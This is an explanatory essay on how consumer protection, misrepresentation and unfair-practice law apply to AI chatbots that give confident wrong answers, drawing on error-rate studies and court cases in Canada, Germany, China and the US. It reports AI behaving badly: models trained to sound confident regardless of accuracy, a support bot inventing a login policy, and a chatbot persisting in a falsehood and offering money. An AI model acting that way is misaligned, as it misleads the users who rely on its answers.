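# Consumer Protection Law and Disclosure of How Reliable AI Answers Are

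## Confident errors and the laws that might apply to them

Consumer protection law covers dealings between businesses and people who buy or use things for private purposes. It limits what a business may claim about its product and what it may leave out, and it determines which contract terms bind the customer and who pays when a product does harm. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot raise these questions because people now ask chatbots about tax, medicines, pensions and voting. The answers are often good, but some are false and worded as confidently as the rest.

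In 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools. One question was how to calculate capital gains tax, the tax on the profit from selling an asset such as shares. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above ordinary search results) gave rates that had stopped applying in October 2024. The old rates were lower, so someone who sold shares and used them in a tax return would underpay. The seller's loss would be the interest, any penalty, and the missed chance to act differently, such as by selling less that year. The unpaid tax would not really be a loss, because it was always due.

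For now, the seller bears the loss. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, discussed whether consumers could get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice, but Which? notes that they cannot yet. The seller could have checked a government page, but Microsoft or Google supplied the wrong rate, perhaps from an outdated web page that somebody else wrote. Whether it is fair to leave the loss with the seller depends a good deal on whether the company could have prevented the error, and so on where such errors come from.

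### Why false answers sound right

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that reads as plausible but is false or unsupported by its source. Some hallucinations are pure invention. When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist. More mundane errors are also common. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable, but some gave outdated information as current, and some gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to the whole country.

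A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous body of writing. The model learns grammar, register and frequently repeated facts this way, but it learns much less about facts that appear only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a theorem about "arbitrary" facts, which cannot be worked out from any pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If a model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the statistics of its training text, it must produce false statements of this type at a rate roughly equal to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the text. Intuitively, the number of facts seen once indicates how many the model never saw, and the model must give some probability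 to statements it cannot distinguish from those unseen facts.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, or on systematic facts like arithmetic. A national tax rate appears on thousands of pages, so the capital gains mistake needs another explanation. Probably the old rate appeared in more years of training text or the search tool fetched an old page, and an engineer can do something about either problem.

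Later training should remove many of the remaining errors, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why it removes fewer than one would hope. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better policy. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining would be better unless the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the existing tests rescored along these lines, because extra hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which makes it harder for a developer to call the problem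 mysterious or unforeseeable.

Chatbots sound confident because of how they are trained. Developers have people rate answers and then train the model to produce the kind that raters like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. The model therefore learns to sound confident whether its answers are right or wrong. A human tax adviser who is unsure will usually sound unsure or look up the answer, and clients learn to notice this, but chatbots give them few such cues. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports on a test in which five earlier chatbots responded to 250 health questions with consistent certainty, few caveats and only two refusals.

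A developer can truthfully say that its model cannot reach zero errors, but this does not show that its present error rate is the best available or that it has nothing more to tell the user. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. That proof concerns every possible question and has no bearing on how often a chatbot gets tax rates wrong. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false items.

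### How often it happens

Error rates vary so much with the questions and the chatbot that a number without both is close to useless.

The most recent figures on an everyday subject come from October 2026, when the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on voting for a nonprofit before the US midterm elections. McQue (2026) covered the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

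Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, describes a larger test of four chatbots on news and consumer questions. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rates are not current. The measure is also strict, since one wrong date counts as much as an invented policy. AI judges graded the answers, after tuning that brought them to 86% agreement with a panel of experts. Still, many of the errors were ones few users would catch, such as a share price off by a few dollars.

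The worst headline figure is for financial questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases. Saturn, a British financial technology firm with an interest in the result, put 121 questions to 18 models for the study. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) makes clear that the 57% includes incomplete answers as well as incorrect ones, which makes the figure somewhat less alarming. Individual errors could still be harmful. Pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and by now old model, could have triggered a £17,500 tax charge.

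In medicine, whether an error could injure someone matters more than whether an answer contains one. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a study of 100 clinical cases in which the share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.5 has since been superseded, and clinical cases are harder than most questions people ask chatbots at home.

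Companies object to tests of this kind, sometimes with reason. Google complained to Which? that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own runs with search switched on gave different results. The accuracy scores that Which? awarded, 58% to 67%, are marks for quality, so they do not mean that a third or more of the answers were wrong. The user's alternative also matters, and for most people with a tax question it is a search engine, not an accountant. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes queries that NPR and the rating firm NewsGuard built around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though AI summaries above search results fared worse.

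The difference in error rates between companies may matter more to the law than any single rate. On the same questions in the same months, one chatbot made a factual error in 9% of its answers and another in 43%. Users see equally smooth prose from both. The size of the gap suggests that developers have some control over their chatbots' error rates.

### Who is involved, and under which law

A developer builds an AI model or offers it to the public as a general chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Google with Gemini. A deployer uses an AI system to deal with its own customers, as Air Canada did with the website chatbot that misstated its refund rules. The user is the person who asks. These are roles rather than types of firm: Google is a developer when it answers a tax question through Gemini, and a deployer if it puts a chatbot on the help page for its own phones. (The EU's AI Act says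 "provider" for roughly the developer's role.)

The two kinds of company can address errors in different ways. An airline knows its fares and can test its chatbot against them or restrict it to them. The developer of a general chatbot cannot foresee every question, but it controls the training, scoring and tone. Their legal ties to the user also differ. Someone who uses ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's terms, whereas an airline's customer has a contract with the airline and usually none with the company that built the underlying model.

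Four bodies of law could reach a wrong answer.

Advertising law governs the claims a company makes to sell its product. The company must have evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, a requirement known as substantiation. A company that advertises accurate tax answers without that evidence can therefore break the law before anyone receives a wrong answer.

The law of unfair practices is wider and can cover what a business leaves out as well as what it says. US law forbids deceptive practices, which are representations or omissions likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to them. It also forbids unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. EU law instead judges unfairness by professional diligence. It separately prohibits misleading omissions, which leave out or obscure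 information the average consumer needs to make a commercial decision. That consumer is assumed to be reasonably informed, observant and cautious.

Contract law determines what the company promised the user and whether a disclaimer in its terms of service holds.

Product safety law sets the standard a product must meet to be sold. Product liability law makes the producer pay for harm caused by a defect, often without proof of carelessness, but it mainly covers injury and property damage. A patient who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice might have a claim, but the share seller, whose loss was a tax penalty, probably would not.

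### Four kinds of disclosure

Much of the argument about these laws is about what the company should have told the user. "Disclosure" can mean four different things, and people arguing for or against it often mean different ones.

- An *identity notice* is a statement that the user is dealing with an AI system, such as a line on a shop's help page reading "You are chatting with a virtual assistant". It contains nothing about accuracy.
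- A *general warning* is a fixed notice that answers may be wrong, the same for every answer. Google told Which? that it builds reminders to double-check information into its products.
- A *reliability figure* is a published number for how often a system is right or wrong on a stated test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, followed one such number through the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026: OpenAI's announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same afternoon, then 4.2% again by the next evening.
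- An *answer-level cue* is a signal attached to one answer, such as a confidence score, highlighting on doubtful words, or the source links that ChatGPT adds when it searches the web.

An identity notice would not have helped the seller of shares, since anyone using Copilot knows that it is an AI system. A general warning would have been true, but it would have appeared under a correct tax rate just as it did under the wrong one. A reliability figure might have helped the seller choose between chatbots if the test used questions like the seller's, which is often not the case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a hallucination test built from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns against reading its rates as those of ordinary use. Only an answer-level cue could have marked this answer as doubtful, and only if the cue tracked accuracy.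 Source links do not necessarily track it. In Forum AI's tests, Claude had the best average source quality of the four chatbots and still made a factual error in 41% of its answers.

Some notices don't fit neatly into any one of the four kinds. Chatbots often end a medical answer with advice to see a professional, which looks like a cue because it appears inside the answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health answers, found that the share containing this advice ranged from 63.5% to 97.7% depending on the model. The share stating that the chatbot is not a doctor ranged from zero to 47.4%, and differed sharply even within one company's products, from 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The audit concludes that "disclosure is a house style rather than a property of the question". If so, the advice to see a professional works as a general warning wherever it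 appears, because its presence depends on which model the user opened and hardly at all on whether the answer is sound.

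## Whose statement is a chatbot's answer?

Most of these laws apply to something a business has said, promised or sold. Before a court can hold a company to a wrong answer, it has to decide whether the company gave that answer, a question lawyers call attribution. The question arises for a chatbot's answer, unlike a printed brochure, because no employee wrote it and perhaps none ever saw it. Companies have therefore argued that someone or something else is responsible. Discussion of attribution usually starts with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision in a dispute over an air fare.

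### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the answer, a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the airline's site, according to which Air Canada did not accept requests after the trip.

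Moffatt booked a flight out for C$794.98 and, a few days later, a flight back for C$845.38. An Air Canada agent had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November and exchanged emails with the company over the winter. In February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page.

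The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots, but did not explain why. The tribunal interpreted this argument as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", the idea that made the case famous. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its site, and it relied on terms in its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy of them.

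Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, rejected all of this and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The individual fares and taxes in the decision actually give damages of C$670.88. Two slips in the addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

### What Moffatt had to prove

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone loss through a careless false statement. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used the term. The claimant must prove five things, and the tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five.

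- *A duty of care.* Air Canada was selling a service and Moffatt was its customer. For Rivers that relationship was enough to oblige the airline to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
- *An untrue or misleading statement.* The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page, and the February email had admitted as much.
- *Carelessness.* Air Canada pointed to the correct page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.
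- *Reasonable reliance.* Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
- *Loss.* Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The damages were the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price, which Rivers worked out from the agent's C$380 because Air Canada offered no other figure.

The argument about the linked page works because the same company published both the page and the chatbot. By contrast, someone who gets one tax rate from ChatGPT and another from a government website has a reason to prefer the website.

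### How much the decision settles

The ruling does not bind any other court. Rivers decided it on written submissions, without a hearing. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to a mailing list of law academics as a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed". An employee argued Air Canada's side. In replies under the same title (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), Daly explained that this tribunal does not generally let lawyers represent the parties.

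The finding of carelessness is the least developed part of the decision. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the decision includes so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. It filed nothing like this, so Rivers had little to base the finding on except the error itself.

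Rivers also did not find that the chatbot used generative AI. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that the chatbot may have been rule-based, picking pre-written replies by keyword, in which case somebody had probably written a bad script or failed to update it. Sookman later added a note citing a Canadian Bar Association article stating that Air Canada's chatbot did not use AI. If that is right, the case did not involve AI, though it is widely read as a precedent on it.

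### Three theories of attribution

The simplest theory, which Rivers adopted, is that the answer is the company's own statement. The company chose to put the chatbot in front of its customers and saves the wages of the staff who would otherwise reply. Customers cannot see how a reply was produced and have little reason to care. Low, in the mailing-list exchange, thought it plain that companies may use any technology to make representations, predictable or partly random, but must expect liability for false ones. Sookman cites an older case that supports this theory, *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

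The judges in *Bockhorst* reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions people give it. That reasoning seems to fit language models less well, because no person writes the sentences a model produces, and its developer often could not have predicted them. This objection probably matters little for careless misstatements, since a court can ask whether the company took care over what it showed customers, whoever or whatever composed it. It matters more for promises, because courts applying contract law look for some sign that the company meant to be bound, and it is hard to see whose intention a generated promise expresses.

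A second theory treats the AI as an agent of whoever deploys it, as a sales clerk is an agent of the shop. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for this in June 2026. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports their argument that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries written by people it hired, and that faulty AI should not excuse it. Agency also usefully limits a business's liability to what its staff appear to have authority to say, so a help-desk chatbot might commit an airline to a refund but not to the sale of an aircraft. On this theory Air Canada should have lost at once, since companies are generally liable for what their agents tell customers at work. The difficulty is that an agent is normally a person, and a chatbot cannot accept authority, exceed it or pay damages for doing so.

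The remaining theory is that the company only passes on information from an independent source. Allan wondered on the mailing list whether Air Canada had this in mind, because courts in England, and he thought Canada, had held that Google was not responsible for search results that no human had selected. That rule is reasonable because a search company cannot check every page on the web, and most people could hardly use the web without search engines. Google now describes its AI summaries in similar terms, telling the technology site The Decoder that they "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). However, a language model can also produce a claim that appears on no web page. There is then no independent source, and the person harmed has nobody but the company to sue.

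### Businesses and a city that misdescribed their own rules

Since *Moffatt*, a much more senior court has reached the same result about a chatbot that did use AI. Aesthetify, a German company selling Botox and similar treatments, had put the chatbot on its website. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes how the chatbot answered that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued to stop the claims, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026.

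Aesthetify argued that the chatbot was a third party, but the Hamm judges treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this ruling and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site. No patient had to prove a loss, because the association only wanted the statements to stop. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had given leave to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case was also easy on its facts, because a clinic can readily check its own directors' qualifications.

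No court has ruled on the next two incidents, but they help test the theories. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by the company Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who wrote to customer support got a reply from "Sam" that attributed the logouts to a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, and there was no such policy. According to eWeek, the email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said the answer came from "a front-line AI support bot", while the company investigated a bug that was logging people out.

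Truell disowned the rule but did not suggest that anyone other than the company had sent the email. Both the own-statement theory and the agent theory fit, and the agent theory fits rather well because customers had good reason to take Sam for an employee. Moffatt wanted the law to make the airline honour the chatbot's version of the rules, which was better for him than the real one, whereas Cursor's users wanted the false rule withdrawn. Only a user who had spent money because of the false rule, say on a second subscription, would have had a loss to claim.

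New York City's chatbot for business owners raises a problem that attribution cannot solve. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) records that the city promised "trusted information" when it launched the chatbot in October 2023. Reporters then got answers saying that businesses could take a cut of their employees' tips and refuse cash, both illegal. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong, the Associated Press (2024) reported, but left the chatbot online. The city added warnings, and a new administration had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

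Although the chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, its answers look like the city's own statements, because the city was using it to answer questions about government rules on its own website. Yet a café owner who relied on the chatbot and kept the tips would still owe them to the staff, who had their own rights and had never spoken to the chatbot. An airline can honor a wrong answer about fares by paying the refund, but a city cannot make an unlawful wage practice legal by standing behind its chatbot's answer.

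### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The best authority against attribution is a ruling on a general chatbot that the Hangzhou Internet Court in China announced on 29 December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) notes that the judgment itself was not public, so what follows depends on reports of it.

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked the app about applying to a university, and it gave false information about a campus. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026), a detailed account in the Chinese legal press, reports that when Liang objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. When he supplied details from the university's own website, the app acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he then filed a claim for 9,999 yuan.

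The court held that the offer was not binding. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it could not make a promise itself or act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model to convey its own intention. Social and commercial custom did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise, and no evidence showed that the company had agreed to be bound by what the app generated.

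The point about legal personality directly contradicts the agent theory. The point about intention is narrower and might not have protected Air Canada, because an airline that installs a chatbot to explain its refunds is using it to convey the airline's position. It is much harder to say the same of a general chatbot that offers money during an argument about a campus.

On the separate issue of the false information about the campus, the court asked whether the company had been careless in running its service. Product liability did not apply because the court had classed the app as a service. The court found no fault because it accepted that the company had displayed notices that answers could be inaccurate and had used standard methods of improving accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before it answers. Rivers inferred carelessness from a wrong answer about one airline's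 refunds, whereas the Hangzhou judges looked at what the company had done to prevent errors. Sookman expected later cases to depend on that kind of evidence.

Liang also lost because he could not show that the error had caused him any loss or influenced his application. A claim from a student who had missed a deadline because of such an error would have been a much harder test of the reasoning. According to CTILS, it is still an open question what a provider owes when a hallucination does real harm.

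### When a search company writes the answer

German courts have dealt with false statements by general AI systems in a different kind of case, brought by organisations that the AI had described wrongly. The organisations wanted the statements stopped, and a court can order that without finding that anyone was careless.

The first of these cases concerned Grok, the chatbot that posts on the social network X under its own account. In August 2025 it answered a user with a list of German organisations supposedly dependent on public money. An association denied receiving any, and LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, granted the association an interim injunction. The court reasoned briefly that the operator had made the posts its own by presenting them on the account. It also thought users would not discount the posts as machine output, because Grok described its statements as based on facts, which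 gave them extra weight.

Google had a better argument in LG München I (2026), a case brought by a publishing house and a related company over Google's AI Overviews. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The Overview for that search opened with "Yes" and connected the publishers with subscription traps and with a dubious firm they had nothing to do with. Google replied that it ran a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine operator usually has to act only after specific notice of an obvious violation, unless a reasonable average user would see the operator as taking responsibility for the content.

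The court decided that the Overview was Google's own statement. It summarised the results in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice for customers. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firm. If Google had been only a conduit, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over the alleged connection, because no website had alleged it.

Google also argued that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court assumed for the sake of argument that users do know this. But a publisher is liable for a misleading headline that makes sense on its own, even if the full article would correct it, and the court applied the same rule to the Overview. It added that a summary that readers had to check link by link would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. A Hangzhou judge, commenting on Liang's case in Song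 and Wu's account, advised the public never to believe such answers without checking them against several sources. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Liang could protect himself by looking up the university, and did, while the Munich publishers could do nothing about readers who failed to check.

This was a regional court's interim ruling, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). The court did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check an Overview begins only once someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice.

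Four days later LG Berlin II (2026) ruled on Overviews that answered requests for "scent twins", cheap perfumes that smell like a famous brand, with lists of sellers and links. The brand's owner sued for trademark infringement and lost. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court thought a reasonably observant user would recognise a search format drawn from other people's pages, since every statement had its link. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents this as the opposite of the Munich ruling. SKW Schwarz considers the two compatible, which seems the better reading. The trademark claim depended on whether Google used the brand in its own commercial communication, whereas the Munich case concerned who had made an accusation. The Munich text also went beyond the search results,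 while the Berlin texts largely kept to them.

### Why the airline is the easier case

An airline makes its own refund rules, so it can check the chatbot against them before launch and honour a wrong answer afterwards. Its customer has paid for a ticket and has no better source on the airline's policy than the airline itself. The own-statement theory therefore seems almost too obvious to need arguing in *Moffatt* and in the Hamm case.

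Hardly any of this applies to a developer whose chatbot is asked about capital gains tax. The developer does not set the rate and cannot honour the old one. The user may have paid nothing, and a government website is a better source. According to CTILS, the Hangzhou court even thought it was not technically feasible to check every answer a general chatbot gives.

The Munich court's partial reply to this was that Google could compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. Such a comparison tests whether the summary is faithful to its sources, which is easier than testing whether it is true. For the seller of shares who got an outdated tax rate, the independent-source theory is strongest if the AI tool accurately repeated an old web page. If the page had the right rate and the summary changed it, the error is the developer's, and a comparison should have caught it.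 The hardest case is an answer the model gives from its training alone. No third party made the statement, so it is difficult to attribute it to anyone but the developer, but there is also no page to compare it with.

Even if the chatbot's answer counted as the developer's statement, the seller would still have to prove most elements of the claim in *Moffatt*. Rivers found a duty of care in the relationship between a business and its paying customer, and a court might not find that a developer owes the same duty to someone using a free chatbot. The seller would also need to show that the developer had been careless about this kind of question, and that it was reasonable to rely on the answer without checking the government's page, even though there may have been a warning on the screen.

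## When a wrong answer is a deceptive or unfair practice

Moffatt won because the tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless. Laws against misleading commercial practices mostly don't require carelessness. A company can break them through an honest mistake, and a public authority can often act before anyone has lost money. But these laws have other conditions, which legislators wrote with advertisements and sales talk in mind. A shop's chatbot fits those conditions easily, but they are harder to apply to a general chatbot, because its answers are the product itself and most of them concern another company's business or are unrelated to any business.

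### The two American tests

In the United States the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness have separate tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, explained in a policy statement of 1983 that deception has three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
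2. The consumer in question is one acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does with regard to a product or service.

Since likelihood is enough, the FTC does not have to show that a claim actually deceived any particular person, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. Nor does it have to show a bad motive. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that motive is irrelevant to deception. (Sayyed used to run the FTC's policy planning office.)

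Showing that a company implied a claim is harder than showing that it stated one. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material. It can find an implied claim from the advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise, Sayyed explains, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood the words, such as a survey. Vague boasts that nobody takes literally are "puffery" and do not count as claims.

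Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A practice can be unfair even if nobody said anything false and each person's injury is small. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cites a court decision under which a small harm to a large number of people counts as substantial injury.

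The FTC has used this test against an inaccurate AI system. Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, ran facial recognition on its shoppers to identify suspected thieves. According to EPIC, the FTC found that continued use of the system had caused substantial injury, and specifically cited the company's failure to monitor, assess or test the accuracy of the matches. The case is the nearest American precedent for treating untested accuracy as unfair in itself. But Rite Aid's shoppers had not chosen to use facial recognition and could do little about a false match, whereas people choose to ask a chatbot a question and can usually look elsewhere for an answer.

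Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. A customer who wants money back has to sue under a state consumer law, and many of those laws use the federal wording.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a general test for unfairness and some more specific ones. Under the general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that field, judged by honest market practice and good faith. Unlike the American test, the general test does not require weighing injury against benefits.

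A misleading action is one of the specific kinds. The trader gives false information, or presents true information deceptively, about one of a list of matters that includes the product's main characteristics, its price, the trader's commitments and the consumer's rights. The information must also be likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. This means a decision about whether or on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or whether to use a right under a contract. Deciding to do nothing counts too. (Misleading omissions have their own test, which Italy's competition authority has applied to AI companies.)

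The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable television customer who wanted to cancel asked which period his last bill covered. The company gave him an end date a month too late, so he cancelled from the wrong day and owed another month's fee. The court held that this single clerical error, made to one person, was a misleading practice, even though it was unintentional and the customer could have found the right date himself. The court had already decided in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a misleading practice is unfair without proof that the trader also breached professional diligence. A trader can therefore break the rule even after taking every reasonable precaution.

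Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the directive's average consumer and transactional decision tests, and its civil ban on misleading actions does not depend on intent either. The ban is slightly wider than the directive's because the false information may relate to any matter relevant to a transactional decision. The Act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

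Australia's rule is the broadest. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans conduct in trade or commerce that misleads or is likely to mislead, whether or not the business intended to mislead or the conduct affected a purchase. The rule is more limited for businesses that only pass on what others say. In *Google v ACCC* (2013), the High Court held that Google had not misled anyone when advertisers put misleading headings on sponsored links, since ordinary users would understand that the advertisers had made the claims. That reasoning would fit an AI answer that quotes a named page, but would hardly fit one that the model composed itself.

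### Three wrong answers

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days, but its own chatbot tells a customer that the period is 60 days, and the customer buys a coat as an early present. A second customer asks a general chatbot about the same shop and gets the same wrong answer. A parent asks the general chatbot how much paracetamol to give a small child, and the answer is twice the right dose. The table gives the likely result under each test and the most difficult element.

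| Wrong answer | US deception | US unfairness | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's bot, shop's own refund rule | Satisfies all three elements | Injury too small, unless the error recurs | Misleading action |
| General chatbot, shop's refund rule | Doubtful representation, doubtful reliance | Small injury, easy to avoid | Probably no commercial practice |
| General chatbot, medicine dose | Doubtful representation | Serious injury; avoidability and benefits in dispute | No transactional decision |

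The shop's bot is a straightforward case of deception. The shop has made an express claim about the terms of a sale, a reasonable customer has no reason to doubt it, and the refund period can easily affect whether someone buys a present in October or waits until December. The FTC would be unlikely to sue over one coat, because the statute requires its cases to be in the public interest. One lost refund would also not be a substantial injury under the unfairness test. But software repeats its mistakes, and if it gave ten thousand customers the same wrong answer, the total injury might be substantial.

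In Europe, misleading a single customer would be enough to make the wrong answer an unfair practice. *UPC Magyarország* involved almost the same facts, except that a human clerk gave the wrong answer instead of a bot. The shop could not defend itself by pointing out that the right period was on its website. The result would be the same if the bot had shortened the period. A customer who is told 14 days and keeps an unwanted coat has made a transactional decision, because keeping a product and not using a contractual right both count.

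When the general chatbot gives the same answer, the shop has made no statement and the developer is not selling the coats. Under American law, two statements might be deceptive. The first is the answer about the shop. Even if a court attributed it to the developer, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable consumer relies on a chatbot for a rule that the shop itself publishes. The second is anything the developer has said about the chatbot. If it advertised the chatbot as reliable for shopping questions, that claim is an ordinary representation about a product, and the wrong answer is evidence that the claim is false.

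The First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government, pushes American law towards the second statement. Commercial speech, chiefly advertising, gets less protection than other speech, and deceptive advertising gets hardly any. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that favours an economic approach to regulation, argues that a chatbot's answers are expressive rather than commercial. On that view, even a false answer is strongly protected unless it falls under one of a few traditional exceptions, such as fraud or defamation. ICLE relies on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The analogy is imperfect because the defendant was boasting at a public meeting, not supplying a service. No court seems to have settled whether a developer's answers to its own customers get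 the same protection.

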